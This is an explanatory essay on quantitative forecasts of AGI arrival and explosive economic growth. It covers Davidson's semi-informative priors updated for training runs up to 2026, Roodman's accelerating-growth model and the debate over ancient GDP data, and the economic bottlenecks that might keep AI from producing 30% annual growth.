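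For 2036, Davidson assumed that the price of computing power would fall another hundredfold, and he tried two budgets for the largest run. The low one was $100 million, which he called conservative because spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The high one was $100 billion, from the upper end of a tentative forecast by Cotra. The two budgets imply 3.3 and 6.3 more orders of magnitude of computing power. The archived web page labels both tables of results "$100 million", but the second is for $100 billion.

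Davidson still needed a first-trial probability. His first method was to estimate how many doublings of computation advance AI as much as one doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. At 11% annual growth, cumulative research doubles about once in seven years. One doubling of research therefore had about the same effect as 5.5 doublings of computation, and Davidson used 5.

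At that rate, an order of magnitude of computation equals about 11 years of typical research. The 17.7 orders of magnitude up to 2020 count as 193 years of failure, and the period from 2020 to 2036 counts as 37 years on the low budget or 69 on the high one. The formula gives 37/(299 + 193 + 37), or 7%, for the low budget and 69/(299 + 193 + 69), or 12%, for the high one, for an average of about 10%.

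The two results depend heavily on how many doublings of computation equal one doubling of research. If one is enough, the results are 13% and 22%. If it takes ten, they are 4.4% and 8.1%. Davidson thought 5 might be too low, since researchers also help in ways that the ImageNet comparison misses, such as inventing new kinds of model. He also admitted that, strictly speaking, his imaginary forecaster should not know about ImageNet.

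### Borrowing from biology

The other way to get a first-trial probability uses earlier estimates by Carlsmith and Cotra. Carlsmith estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain performs around 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up and learning. Cotra estimated that all nervous systems together performed 10⁴¹ FLOP over the course of evolution.

Davidson turned these into forecasting rules. The lifetime rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, and counts failures from 1956. The evolution rule gives it a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, but counts failures only from 10²¹ FLOP. Davidson reasons that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. Two weeks of brain computation is about 10²¹ FLOP, so smaller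 runs could not have produced AGI and their failure is not evidence.

The later start makes a big difference. There are twenty orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, and GPT-3 covered only 2.5 of them. The evolution rule gives 6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3), or 22%, by 2036 with the high budget and 13% with the low one. The lifetime rule gives 16% and 8.9%. In another version, Davidson spread an 80% chance evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude and left 20% for anything beyond, which gave 28% and 15%.

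Averaging these three biological versions with the research comparison raised the central figure for computation from about 10% to 15%. Davidson attributed most of the increase to the late start, which now had half the weight and which ignores almost all the failures from before machines were big enough. Ignoring them is reasonable if the brain is a good guide to the minimum computing power AGI needs, but that is an assumption about how AGI will work.

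Davidson said that this route "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". He didn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, but he included them because their results were broadly similar to those of his other methods, which he took as a sign of robustness.

### Weighting rules that disagree

To get a single forecast, Davidson first tried giving each kind of trial a third of the weight, which came to about 8%. But fixed weights don't account for how well each rule fits the past. The rules that implied a high chance of AGI before 2020 fit it poorly, since AGI had not arrived by then.

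He therefore used a hyperprior, which weights each rule by how plausible it seemed before research began. He then multiplied each weight by the probability that the rule had assigned to what happened.

Suppose we start with equal weights on two calendar-year rules, one with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and the other with 1/100. The 1/10 rule gave a 12% chance that the first 64 years would pass without AGI, and the 1/100 rule gave 61%. Multiplying the equal weights by these figures and rescaling them to add up to 100% leaves the 1/10 rule with 17% and the 1/100 rule with 83%. The 1/10 rule gives an 18% chance of AGI by 2036 and the 1/100 rule gives 8.9%, so the new weights lower the average from 13% to 10%.

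Davidson at first thought this revision was optional, but an example with a button changed his mind. In the example, someone is 50% sure that a button is dead and 50% sure that it makes a sound on half of all presses. If they never revise those weights, they will give every press a 25% chance of a sound, and so a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. This contradicts their belief that there is a 50% chance the button will never make a sound. An opponent could use the contradiction to offer them a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.

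The revision mostly lowers high forecasts that start in 1956. It barely touches the evolution rule, because so few failures count against it.

One further rule is that AGI is impossible, which Davidson began at 10% in his central estimate.

### What the 8% is made of

The table shows the results of applying the formula above to the central inputs. In this calculation, the largest training run of 2036 costs $1 billion, which is between the two budgets Davidson tried earlier.

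| Rule | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Revised weight | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Computation, compared with research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Computation, lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Computation, evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

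Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives 7.4%. Davidson's own calculation came to 7.5%, which he reported as about 8%.

The evolution rule contributes 2.8 of those 7.4 points, more than any other, although its initial weight was only 15%. Together with the lifetime rule, it accounts for nearly half of the headline figure. If all 30% of the weight given to computation had gone to the comparison with research, the total would have been 5.8%, so the biological comparisons matter considerably but aren't decisive.

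Davidson set the initial weights by intuition and built two other versions to show how far a reasonable person might differ from him. The low version gives a 1% probability of AGI by 2036, using a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on computation and a 20% initial probability that AGI is impossible. The high version gives 18%, using a first-trial probability of 1/100, a $100 billion training run and 80% of the weight on late start-times. He regarded both as quite extreme because each shifts several unrelated inputs in the same direction.

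By 2100, the central estimate is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. It rises only 12 points in the 64 years after 2036 because Davidson assumed that the growth of research would then drop to 4.3% a year and the budget for the largest training run would stop rising, so runs would grow only as computation got cheaper. There would be fewer trials each year, and each failure would lower the odds for the next. According to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the central estimate passes 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% this century. Cotra's draft, by contrast, gave transformative AI an almost 80% chance by 2100.

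No one had developed AGI by the end of 2025. If research and computation grew as Davidson expected, this lowers the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

### The training runs since 2020

Computation grew much faster. The amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI in September 2026, was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 1,600 times as much as GPT-3's. Developers now disclose little about their models, so someone has probably carried out a larger run since.

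Training budgets have also exceeded the low forecast. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg used Epoch AI's estimates to chart the cost of the most expensive known training run up to July 2026. That cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023.

| Assumed budget for the largest run by 2036 | Computation it would buy, on Davidson's prices | Known runs by 2026 |
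|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Budget passed, computation nearly matched |
| $1 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Budget a few times higher, computation 13 times higher |
| $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Budget hundreds of times higher, computation 1,300 times higher |

The dollar figures are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI spreads the cost of the hardware over its working life and adds the cost of energy, all in 2023 prices. Its results are quite uncertain. Computation is a better basis for comparison, and it's also the quantity used in the rule.

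The number of trials between two record runs, C₁ and C₂, is ln(C₂/C₁)/ln(1.01), which gives 746 from GPT-3 to Grok 4. For the whole period from 2020 to 2036, Davidson allowed for 772 trials in his low-budget case and 1,004 in his central case, which had a $1 billion budget. Nearly all the trials in the low case, and about three-quarters of those in the central case, were therefore completed in roughly five years.

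Rerunning the rule from the end of 2026 requires assuming that AGI has not arrived by then and that Grok 4 still holds the record. The other inputs are Davidson's: one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year, and five doublings of computation for each doubling of research. In 1% steps, M is about 6,330. There had been about 4,090 failures by 2020, and the 746 since then bring the total to about 4,830.

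If the largest run of 2036 reaches 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as in the $100 billion case, there are 721 trials to come. The chance of AGI is then 721/(6,330 + 4,830 + 721), or 6.1%. The table also shows results for two other run sizes, and for the evolution rule with the same record.

| Largest run by the end of 2036 | Compared with research | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the $1 billion case | 2.3% | 4.2% |
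| 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the $100 billion case | 6.1% | 11% |
| 5 × 10³³ FLOP, fivefold growth every year | 13% | 21% |

Calculated from 2020, the comparison with research gave 8.8% for the first of these runs and 12% for the second. The new figures are lower because most of the growth that was still to come in 2020 has now happened without producing AGI. If an undisclosed run was five times as large as Grok 4's record run, the 6.1% falls to 4.7%.

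The most important question now is how much further the growth can go. The last row is an upper limit, because at the prices Davidson expected for 2036, such a run would cost over $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The $1 billion case looks too low, since another two years at the recent pace would take the record past it. Fivefold growth a year would reach the $100 billion case in about four and a half years.

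Growth in training computation may slow before that. Epoch AI found that about a third of the growth since 2018 had come from longer training runs, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't make up for it with more chips.

Counting only record training runs has also become a poorer measure of effort. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 adds no trials under Davidson's definition. Yet the company's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

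## Does the long history of economic growth point to an explosion?

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so anyone who expects it this century also expects the world economy to grow about ten times as fast as it does now. That is very hard to believe based on the last 150 years of growth, but easier to believe based on the last 10,000.

### Two trends that disagree

Income per person in the United States, the usual proxy for the world's leading economies, has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no sign of speeding up. If this continues, gross world product will grow slightly faster than 2% a year until 2100, because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) called this the "standard story".

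Economists mostly don't expect explosive growth. In the most recent survey of forecasts to 2100 that Davidson could find, the experts expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year, and all of them put a 90% chance on average growth staying below 5%. But the survey gave them growth data only for 1900 to 2000, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

Economic growth sped up enormously before 1900. The rates below come from the gross world product (GWP) estimates in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

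| Period | Average growth of GWP per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–2019 | 3.1% |

Davidson pointed out that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern held, the next tenfold rise, to 30%, would take a few decades.

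### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

Roodman started from an equation that earlier researchers had used for population:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Y is GWP, dY/dt is how fast it rises, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. With B = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the economy doubles its growth rate.

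To find where this leads, move everything containing Y to one side, which gives Y^(−1−B) dY = s dt, and integrate from today, when output is Y₀:

Y₀^(−B) − Y^(−B) = sBt

The right-hand side rises steadily with time, so Y^(−B) must fall steadily, and it reaches zero at a definite date. Since Y^(−B) is the same as 1/Y^B, it can be zero only if output is infinite. The time left until then is:

t = 1/(sBY₀^B) = 1/(B × today's growth rate)

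With growth of 3% and B = 0.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years.

In this example, the economy takes 33 years to quadruple, by which time it is growing at 6% a year. The next quadrupling takes about 17 years, the one after that about 8, and each later one half as long as the one before. These times add up to 67 years, at which point output becomes infinite. Growth passes 30% a year after 60 years, when output is 100 times what it is today. With steady growth of 3%, output would be about six times today's level by then.

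In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that Roodman took to be a joke. The equation required the population growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Adding chance

History is bumpier than this curve. Roodman therefore added random shocks, using mathematics that economists had developed for share prices:

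dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the accelerating growth from before. The second, δY, allows for gain or loss at a constant rate, such as when people forget knowledge. In the third, dW is a tiny random step, up or down, and σ sets how large the shocks are. Roodman chose this form for the shocks partly because it makes the equation solvable, and acknowledged that it might not reflect how random history has been.

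The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Roodman simulated history from 10,000 BCE many times. The economy took off before 3000 BCE in one run and had still not taken off by 5000 CE in others.

His main data series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The best fit to its 35 data points has B = 0.55, and the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years.

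Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable. But in the fitted model, output starting from its 2019 level has about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of never becoming infinite.

The 16-year margin covers only the uncertainty within one version of the model. Roodman used one figure per decade after 1950 because yearly figures include booms and slumps that soon reverse and could hide the long-run tendency. The median date becomes 2073 with yearly figures, or 2041 if the series keeps one figure per decade but starts a million years ago. He only mildly preferred the version that gives 2047.

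### Why 2047 is so soon

Counting from 2019, the 67 years in the simple example would end in about 2086, while Roodman's median date is 2047. His slightly higher B explains only a few years of the difference. The main reason is that his model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy instead of using the rate observed in 2019. With GWP in billions of dollars, the fitted values give 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552, which is 7.1% a year. At that rate, the formula gives about 25 years to infinity, and the random shocks delay the median date slightly, to 2047.

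Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%. The date of 2047 therefore assumes that growth will immediately return to a curve it has fallen far below. Starting from 3% and keeping Roodman's B, output would become infinite in about 2080.

The next table compares the fitted equation's growth rate at the start of each decade with the average growth rate over that decade in Roodman's data. Both columns use continuous compounding.

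| Decade | Growth from the fitted equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970s | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980s | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990s | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000s | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010s | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Growth was above the curve in the 1960s and 1970s and has been below it ever since. By 2026 the curve reaches almost 10% a year, far above the world economy's actual growth. Roodman posted the technical paper on a preprint server in May 2026, but he has not refitted the model to data from after 2019.

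He tested how well the model would have predicted the past. For a series of dates from 1600 on, he fitted it only to earlier data and checked where the actual figure fell in the range it predicted. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures from 1990 on were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, but they come in runs, which suggests that something changed during the industrial revolution and again in the late twentieth century.

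### What Roodman made of the infinity

Roodman tried to make sense of the infinity by looking for what the equation leaves out. It omits the time new inventions take to spread, which is enough to prevent a true infinity but still allows output to become enormous. It also keeps its constants fixed, although people change their behaviour when circumstances change.

The third omission is nature. In a more detailed simulation, Roodman let production use up natural resources faster than they could recover. The economy took off as before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to almost nothing. Roodman concluded that the model's prediction of infinite output is a sign of instability, which could lead to either explosion or collapse. If growth does explode again, he thought AI would be the most plausible cause.

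This is a sensible way to read the result, but it removes most of the result's value for forecasting. The equation doesn't show when the missing factors will start to matter, so 2047 no longer means much as a date. The model also can't be used to estimate how likely a boom is compared with a collapse.

A commenter on a forum post of Vox's newsletter about the work argued that adding randomness was a useful technical fix but gave no new insight into whether an explosion would happen. The commenter said that models of early growth usually fit well for a while and then stop working, as the population model did once people no longer had more children as they got richer.

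### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody measured GWP in 5000 BCE, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For most dates before 1500 he had no direct estimate of income, so he assumed that it rose and fell with population. As a result, his figures show average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. Most of the early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally made numbers up.

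Roodman gave the oldest figures a third as much weight as modern ones. He also tried multiplying or dividing all the figures, the oldest by about 2.7 and later ones by less, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. So errors in the ancient data hardly affect the date, but they matter much more to whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution. That early acceleration is the main reason for treating acceleration as a long-run law.

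Ben Garfinkel, who had commented on Roodman's paper, examined that question in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He mainly challenged a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which argued that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the world's population. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, he estimated B at between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration, and its upper end is just below the 0.56 that Roodman found for population up to 2019.

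Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply showing how much the evidence that growth sped up depends on the GWP estimate for the year 1. In Roodman's data, GWP grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. Roodman's figures show only a 49-fold increase, so growth must have sped up. But suppose the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled between then and 1500. The same calculation then gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier 10,000 years, which is close enough to 49 that growth may not have sped up.

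In Roodman's data the economy grew 3.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500, so an error of less than a factor of two in the figure for year 1 would be enough. He put the uncertainty in that figure at plus or minus 75%. Christiano accepted that errors this large were plausible and that the data for this period could not settle the matter.

### One jump or steady acceleration?

Garfinkel proposed instead that growth jumped once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution, when societies went from farming to industry. He pointed out that in that period energy came increasingly from coal instead of plants and animals, more people learned to read, and organised research began. He doubted that one simple equation could describe foragers, farmers and factory workers.

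Christiano thought steady but noisy acceleration was the simpler hypothesis and should be favored when the data are poor. A theory with separate growth rates for foraging, farming and industry has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that growth had clearly accelerated since 1500, the only period with reasonable data. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would produce the same pattern. Part of the early rise may also have been a one-time effect of maize and potatoes arriving from the Americas.

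Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Kremer's version requires B to be 1, but output becomes infinite in finite time for any B above zero. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and even that all of them might be over.

But a history of jumps doesn't rule out another. Roodman noted that in 2000 Hanson had modelled past growth as a series of separate eras and concluded that in the next one the economy might double in days or weeks. Garfinkel similarly conceded that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a simple outside view would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though it wouldn't indicate when.

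Their views ended up closer than they began. Garfinkel still thought there was less reason to expect an explosion than people who relied on Kremer supposed. Christiano concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record, but he considered that a big change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past. Karnofsky wrote in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that the data were a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth and that he was far from confident.

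Some evidence doesn't depend on ancient GWP. Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE, and found that the more people a region had at the start, the more advanced its technology was by 1500, with no exceptions. The chance of the two rankings matching exactly by luck is 1 in 120. Davidson counted this as evidence for steady acceleration, and he counted Roodman's trouble with the industrial revolution as evidence for a single jump. He thought the process behind steady acceleration had probably been important, but he didn't think it explained everything.

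### How much weight Davidson gave the extrapolation

Judging from the two trends alone, Davidson relied more on the steady 2% growth for the next few years, because its data are recent and better. For later in the century, he gave more weight to the 10,000-year record. He would neither have ruled out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expected it.

Davidson also worked out when Roodman's model would first produce growth of 30% a year. The median was 2043, with an 80% chance of reaching that rate between 2034 and 2065. But he did not adopt this as a forecast. In the model, as in Kremer's, more output supports more people, who then have more ideas. That stopped being true in the leading economies around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson thought this was probably why growth had stopped accelerating, and that no one should trust the model's extrapolation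 past that point unless AI becomes able to replace human workers.

That condition greatly limits the long record's use in an AI timeline. Roodman's data contain nothing about AI, so 2043 and 2047 are not evidence of when it will arrive. At most, the record shows that growth has risen far above its previous range before, as it would again if it reached 30%. This removes one reason for dismissing Cotra's forecast.

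## What could stop AI from causing explosive growth?

Davidson argued that AI able to replace human workers could cause explosive growth, because people could then use extra output to add AI workers as well as machines. Those workers would produce more output and more ideas, so each doubling of the economy could come sooner than the last. He thought such AI would have a more than one-in-three chance of doing so, which still leaves a substantial chance that something would prevent it.

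In setting his probabilities, he counted growth as explosive only if it stayed above 30% a year for more than a decade. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output by about 14. An obstacle that kept the total gain below that, or spread it over much more than ten years, would therefore prevent explosive growth even if AI still made the world several times richer.

### Work that machines can't do

Decades of automation have not sped up growth, and Davidson used the example of making cheese sandwiches to explain why. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person still assembles the sandwiches, a shop can't sell them faster than that person works.

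Suppose a sandwich shop has 100 workers. Fifty make bread and cheese, the other fifty assemble the sandwiches, and together they produce 50 sandwiches an hour. Then a machine starts making the bread and cheese for free. If everyone switches to assembly, the shop produces 100 sandwiches an hour. It can't exceed that, however good the machine becomes, because each sandwich still takes the same amount of assembly. If the workers who made bread and cheese can't learn to assemble, output doesn't rise at all.

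The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy that needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If humans still do a fraction f of the work, output can rise to at most 1/f times its old level. Output can rise 14-fold only if machines do about 93% of the work.

Real economies are more flexible, since customers might accept a plainer sandwich with more cheese. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for fixed proportions and rises as it gets easier to make up for less of one thing with more of another. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated the gain if AI does unlimited amounts of every automated task and people move to the rest. For σ between 0 and 1, their formula simplifies to:

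gain = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if half the work stays human | If a quarter does | If a tenth does | Largest human share that allows a 14-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold | 7% |
| 1/3 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold | 17% |
| 1/2 | 4-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold | 27% |
| 2/3 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 1,000-fold | 42% |

Erdil and Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, cited estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily machines replace workers in the US economy today. Those values would favour the lower rows, but how easily one finished task makes up for another could be quite different. They also admitted that nobody has good information about f.

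The table also overstates AI's potential effect on output because it assumes AI can do unlimited work, which no real system can. If AI adds only nine times as much work as people now do on each task, output can grow at most tenfold, even if every task is automated. By their estimate, all the computing hardware in the world at the time could simulate at most about 100 million workers.

Davidson had already argued about these numbers with Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. Jones calculated that if AI did half the economy's tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used an elasticity of 2/3 and got a fourfold rise.

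Davidson's figure matches the formula if the people whose tasks AI takes over don't move to the remaining ones. If they do move, the gain is eightfold. Jones's 50% gain is less than the doubling in the sandwich shop, so he also seems to assume that many of these people don't move. If nobody moves, a 50% gain implies an elasticity of about 0.37. On any of these figures, automating half of all tasks gives much less than a 14-fold gain.

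Jones thought history supported the view that bottlenecks would limit growth from AI. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, but such feats barely affect GDP because agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by over 30% a year, but economic growth has not sped up.

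Davidson answered that full automation would be different in kind, since no human task would be left to hold the others back. The sandwich arithmetic shows how abrupt the change could be. Suppose machines take over one more percentage point of the work each year. Going from 50% to 51% raises the most the economy can produce by 2%, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it. Growth passes 30% a year only after machines do 96% of the work.

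This also weakens the objection that automation will be slow. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is growth of only 12% a year, which isn't explosive. But Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out that the gains would be uneven, because automating the last tasks would add far more output than automating the first. They thought 30 to 40 years was about the longest plausible delay.

All of this assumes that the last few percent of tasks can be automated. Davidson thought they could, because people have a finite set of abilities and a machine that matched them all would leave nothing to automate. He acknowledged that any answer to this question involved speculation.

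Much of the remaining work is physical. The Understanding AI article *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, based on interviews with several people in this debate, warned that robots able to fix a toilet or look after a toddler might be as hard to create as human-level software. Jones told the newsletter that robots with human physical and mental abilities could bring "really rapid growth". He and Davidson disagreed more about whether automation would ever be complete than about what complete automation would do.

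### When people want something else

Even if machines could do everything, people might not want much more of what machines make. Suppose people spend equally on two products, and AI raises productivity by 50% a year in one and 10% in the other. Overall productivity grows by 30% at first. But as the first product gets cheaper, people who want some of both spend a shrinking share of their money on it, and overall growth falls towards 10%. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it has shifted spending from food and manufactured goods to services for generations.

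Another economist who reviewed Davidson's report thought limited demand would almost certainly prevent explosive growth in output. Even if AI could replace people in every task, this reviewer put the chance of such growth near 0%, and the chance of explosive growth in productivity at perhaps 20%. One reason for the gap is that people work less as they get richer. If productivity rises by 30% and people cut back on work and investment by as much, output doesn't grow. The reviewer also pointed out that very rich people don't own thousands of refrigerators, and that some things, such as a restaurant dinner with a spouse, don't get better by becoming more efficient.

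Davidson replied that average world income was about a sixth of the American average, so billions of people could consume far more before running out of ordinary wants. He added that countries competing for military power might spend more on weapons as AI made them cheaper, and that people would probably always pay for better health. The reviewer largely accepted the points about poverty and health, and allowed that demand might not stop productivity growth until productivity reached 100 or even 1,000 times today's level. Even a limit of 100 times would leave room for more than 17 years of growth at 30% a year, so the near-zero estimate depends on demand slowing growth long before stopping it.

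People may also insist that humans do some tasks. Audiences still pay to watch chess grandmasters, for example, even though programs can beat all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu guessed that people would want only humans for 5% to 10% of current tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of thousands. Even if the share were a quarter and the elasticity 1/3, output would rise eightfold, which Erdil and Besiroglu thought enough for explosive growth if it took less than a decade. But their definition requires only one year in which output is 30% above its previous peak. Davidson's requires a decade of such growth, which would take more than an eightfold gain.

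In his review, *Comments on GWP Growth*, University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek imagined two trading islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The AIs' technology doubles every year. The humans sell them oil and buy marvellous services in return, but those services are a small part of what humans consume, and energy becomes more expensive. The AI economy almost doubles each year while human GDP grows modestly.

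Korinek considered this kind of stagnation one of the central scenarios. Official statistics measure what people consume and invest, and most of what an AI system uses counts only as an input. This should not reassure a funder worried about AI, because AI could meet Karnofsky's test for transformative AI, changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did, without ever producing the growth in Cotra's definition.

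### More researchers, harder research

New ideas have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that φ in the earlier equation for technology and research is −2.1 for the US economy as a whole. At that value, doubling all the research ever done improves technology by only about 25%.

Davidson replied that models of explosive growth already allow for this. Suppose output doubles, and people reinvest it so that the number of AI workers and machines and the total amount of research all double too. Twice the workers and machines produce twice the output, and if the extra research makes technology 25% better, output rises to 2.5 times its previous level. Output has grown by more than the inputs, so the next doubling comes sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth still accelerates as long as doubling the workers and machines raises output by at least 60%.

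AI might do all the research while people still make the goods. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this case and found that growth slows over time if φ is below zero. Davidson answered that growth would still rise for a while, and that automated researchers could then work on automating production. He also cited much higher estimates of φ in the fields that matter most for building AI: 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software.

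He later put more emphasis on automated research. According to Understanding AI, he expected human-level AI to let people put billions of virtual researchers to work improving AI, which would then automate nearly all cognitive tasks. This addresses the worry about a shortage of researchers but not the worry about a shortage of data.

Jones argued that infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, so scientists need new observations to choose between them. If an AI system needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait years for someone to build one. Jones also wrote in 2021 that machine learning was far from taking over general cognitive work. Today's systems are far closer, but that progress doesn't shorten experiments such as a five-year drug trial.

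The objection that physical experiments would limit growth deserves a fuller answer than it has received. Davidson included experiments in a list of possible bottlenecks and replied to the whole list at once. He wrote that there would be huge incentives to remove bottlenecks, that AI workers could run much faster than people, and that biological populations can grow faster than 30% a year. None of that shows how quickly experiments could be done. He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50% and said he had spent very little time on the question. Erdil and Besiroglu did not examine experiments separately. The problem is probably mild for software, where tests are quick and cheap, and much worse for medicine and heavy industry.

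### Energy, land and time to build

Physical limits look too distant to prevent explosive growth, which needs to last only a decade. Growth can't continue forever on a finite planet, though, and Jones warned that 30% annual growth for a century would make people 250 billion times richer.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the land needed rose in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% growth. Nobody would want to live on a planet with all its habitable land built over, and better technology would make that unnecessary. The calculation shows only that land would not stop the growth in its first decade.

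The speed of construction is a more serious problem. Growth of 30% a year doubles output in under three years, and Jones doubted that anyone could replace equipment and infrastructure that fast. Replacing horses with aeroplanes meant building airports and supply chains and learning new skills. More machines don't always help, either. Self-driving cars save the driver's labour, but adding more of them won't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Someone has to invent a new way to travel before the trip gets faster.

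Erdil gave a partial answer in an interview with Understanding AI, suggesting that growth might come mainly from better and newer things, and less from greater quantities. For example, airlines can make journeys much more comfortable even if planes can't fly much faster. Samuel Hammond, an economist who was sceptical of explosive growth, said that you "can't cure cancer twice", so these improvements run out too.

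The best precedent for rapid construction is China, which has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI could plausibly help double the 15% rate. But China reached that rate only once, and it was largely installing technology that other countries had already developed.

They also used the historical record to estimate the chance of a bottleneck, applying a version of Laplace's rule. Growth rates rose about 30-fold from the early farming era until slower population growth began to hold them back. From this single case, the rule gives a 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settled on a substantially lower figure, partly because a larger AI workforce could still raise growth for a while even if a bottleneck appeared. One past bottleneck is too little evidence to make the 40% estimate more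 reliable than the lower one.

### People who say no

New technology makes old skills and equipment worth less, so the people who have them resist it. Jones expected resistance from pilots, doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions. Governments already struggle to deal with workers displaced at ordinary rates of growth. Most people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology, and consumption there is 5 to 20 times, or even 100 times, lower than in the leading economies.

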